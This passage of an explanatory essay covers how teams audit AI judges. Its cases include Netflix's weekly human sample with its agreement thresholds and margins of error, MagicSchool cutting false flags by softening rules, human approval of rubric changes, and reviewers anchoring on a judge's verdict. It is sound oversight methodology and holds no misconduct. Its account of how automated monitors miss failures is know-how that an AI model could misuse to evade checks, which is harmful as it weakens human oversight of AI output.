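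AI judges can also agree on an item that divides people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners gave the same essay scores of 1, 7 and 8 under the same rubric. The candidate had reasoned correctly but hadn't cited the relevant section of the law. One examiner treated the omission as decisive, and the other two took off a few points. Three AI judges gave similar scores in between. A split-panel trigger would not have sent this essay to a person, although the examiners read the rubric differently.

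### How well judges report that a rule doesn't decide

Of these triggers, only an explicit "the rule does not decide this" verdict concerns the rule itself. When Pan and colleagues told GPT-6.1-sol to defer on artificial conflicts between criteria, it always did. Given the same instruction, Qwen3.8-27B still named a winner in 31 of the 400 cases, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 84.

The verdict is much less dependable on ordinary chatbot answers. In about a third of its judgments, GPT-6.1-sol missed a conflict that people saw, and three Qwen models did so in 54 to 86 percent of theirs. In those cases, all four models followed the instruction but found no conflict in their own scores.

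When the scores are right, a verdict that the criteria conflict is a very efficient way to find likely errors. Pan and colleagues took a dataset in which people had scored pairs of answers on four criteria and then named an overall winner, and predicted the winner from the average of the four scores. About 8 percent of the predictions were for pairs whose criteria conflicted so much that the winner depended on their exact weights, and those pairs contained 54 percent of the errors. All of these experiments involve conflicts between criteria, so they don't show whether a judge would report a vague term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to an OpenAI rubric for political bias that relies on phrases like "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions define differently.

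A team can easily use both the flip trigger and the explicit verdict, since the first takes one extra call and the second takes a line in the prompt. A labeler can settle flipped pairs, but pairs that the rule doesn't decide should go to whoever is responsible for the rule. If a labeler settles one of those, the team gains a label but the rule stays unclear.

### Netflix's weekly sample

Triggers find only errors that leave some sign, so people also have to check labels that nobody doubted. Netflix does this for AI-written explanations of why it recommends a title, which might compare a holiday romance with another one the member has watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI judges, each applying one mandatory criterion to hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. If an explanation fails,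 the writing model gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times, before Netflix drops the explanation.

Each week during the trials, staff drew about 300 explanations in fixed proportions from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that Netflix dropped. They favored newer titles, where they expected problems to appear first. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct. Netflix then compared the judge's score on each measure with the raters' own scores. The judge had to satisfy

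judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters match the majority on 90, 86 and 82 percent of items, their average is 86 and the standard deviation is 4, so the judge needs at least 78 percent, two standard deviations below the average. In a week with harder items, the raters' scores would probably spread out and the minimum would fall. One careless rater would also lower it.

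A team that copies this rule should compare both the judge and each rater with the *other* raters, as the alternative annotator test does. Comparing them with the majority puts the judge at a disadvantage, because each rater helps decide the majority. Three independent raters who are each right 84 percent of the time will each match their majority on 87 percent of items, while an equally accurate judge will match it on only 79 percent.

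Netflix's judges stayed within the limit every week of a five-week test, so the company never had to retune them. That is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. At 80 percent agreement, the margin of error for a sample of 300 is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. A fall from 80 to 77 percent could easily look like chance, yet for a judge that labels 200,000 pairs a week it would mean 6,000 more labels that people reject. The margin for a change between two weeks is larger still, about 6.4 points. The measure Netflix cares about most is the share of bad explanations that the judge catches, and it depends only on the explanations that people fail. If there were 60 of those in a week's sample, the margin would be about 10 points.

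A sample of 300 would therefore catch a sudden break like MagicSchool's but not a slow decline. Pooling five weeks of samples cuts the margin of error to about two points but delays the warning. The fixed set of pairs recommended earlier for detecting model changes also helps.

Reading the samples was more useful than the statistics. Reviewers repeatedly found problems that didn't show up in the agreement scores, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared labels but came from very different cultures. Other explanations met every mandatory criterion but were still confusing. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post, some passed a criterion because of a single empty adjective like "exciting". In each case, the judge may have applied the rule correctly, but the rule was inadequate. Human labelers could once report such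 problems, and Netflix recovered some of this feedback by paying people to keep reading samples.

### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem, because its judges sent people too much. The judges look for faults such as mishandled distress, flattery or false claims. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had flagged 140,000 failures in six months and that a second AI model did not confirm 94 percent of them.

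The team made three changes to 21 judges. It chose the best model for each judge. It ran most judges several times on each response and flagged the response only if every run failed it. It also made many of the rules more lenient, by passing judgment calls, by failing a response only when a fault dominated it, or by replacing checklists with a verdict on the whole response.

On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Reviewers confirmed 24 of the original flags and 43 of the later ones, so the share of correct flags rose from 0.6 to 48.9 percent. Reviewing 88 flags is far easier than reviewing 4,002, but the two audits used different methods. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, while the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones. If 2 percent of the dismissed flags had been real failures, the original judges would have found about 104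 failures, more than twice the 43 found by the new judges.

Softening the rules may therefore have done more harm than the figures suggest. As a safeguard, the team wrote 570 severe failures, and the new judges caught all of them. But the team had removed borderline cases from that set, which are the ones softer rules are most likely to miss. Some judges were also tested on very few severe cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5 percent.

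Under the old flattery rule, three phrases of excessive praise were enough to fail a short passage. The new rule requires at least five for a failure, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching. That may be a better rule for a classroom, but it is a different policy, not just a more accurate reading of the old one.

Requiring every run to agree also means missing more real failures. If each run caught a real failure 90 percent of the time, independently, three runs would all catch it 73 percent of the time and five runs 59 percent. Runs of the same model usually agree, so the actual drop is probably smaller.

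Rohlfs and colleagues accept these risks because analysts' time is scarce and other safeguards protect students directly, but they say the same design would be wrong for frontline moderation. It would also be risky for training labels, because "pass if it's a judgment call" turns every unclear case into a label that favors the answer. MagicSchool records split verdicts in a lower-priority list. A team producing training labels could do the same and have the person responsible for the rule read 20 of them a week.

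### Approving changes to a rule

Netflix lets a language model draft new rubric wording from the judge's errors, but a person must approve the draft before it goes live, and the company keeps the old version in case it needs to revert. When the paper was written, no draft triggered by the automatic alarm had reached that stage. When reviewers found a recurring problem, writing experts revised the guidelines themselves. The human raters and the AI judges work from the same guidelines, so each revision applies to both. This keeps their labels comparable, but agreement can also stay high after a bad revision, because both follow the same bad rule.

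The person who approves a change therefore needs to see how it affects the judgments of actual items. At MagicSchool, one proposed safety rule passed a response that helped a student with schoolwork but ignored a clear sign of distress in the student's message. The team rejected the proposal because that case was in its set of severe failures.

An approver who sees only the overall error rate can miss the effect of a rule change. When Pan and colleagues limited how much weight each of the four criteria could have, the rule decided 756 more comparisons. The overall error rate rose only from 0.87 to 0.97 percent, but the rule was wrong on 3.9 percent of the new decisions, compared with 0.9 percent of the old ones.

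It helps to give one named person this responsibility for each rule, because questions sent to a committee or a shared inbox can easily go unanswered. That person should see the old and new wording, every test item whose label changes, and the results on severe cases. Someone else should draft the change, since the drafter may be trying to reduce the number of flags. After approval, the team has to decide whether to relabel older items, because the training data will mix two policies if those items keep their old labels.

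### When reviewers see the judge's verdict first

All of this assumes that people form their own opinions. A common objection is that a reviewer who sees the judge's verdict will tend to approve it, so human review becomes a formality.

In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a project on social bias in chatbots, annotators first labeled responses on their own. They then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge, with its label and reasoning in view, and found many of its labels acceptable. They may have noticed something they had missed, or the judge's reasoning may have swayed them. The paper warns against counting these cases as independent agreement.

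*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected AI-supplied labels on tables of emissions data. Those with more negative attitudes toward AI made more corrections and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct labels. This suggests that the others trusted the AI too much. However, more than half of the participants never answered the attitude questions.

The evidence on the other side is thin. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had two annotators label emotions in short texts, first with a model's labels in view and then without them. Without the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer. The researchers went back to showing the labels. The experiment had two annotators, 40 texts in the first round and no written definitions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

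The objection is strong enough that raters should label audit samples without seeing the judge's verdict, because these samples are meant to measure the judge independently. If a rater needs three minutes per item without the verdict and two with it, labeling 300 items blind takes 15 hours instead of 10. For items sent to people because of a flip or a split, reviewers can record their own label first, then read the judge's reasoning and note whether they changed their minds, which preserves their original opinion and still gives them a second look.

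A team can also measure the problem by mixing in items whose correct label it already knows, then showing half the reviewers a wrong verdict and the other half none. If reviewers find the right label 85 percent of the time without a verdict and 60 percent with a wrong one, showing the verdict lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points on the items where human review matters most.
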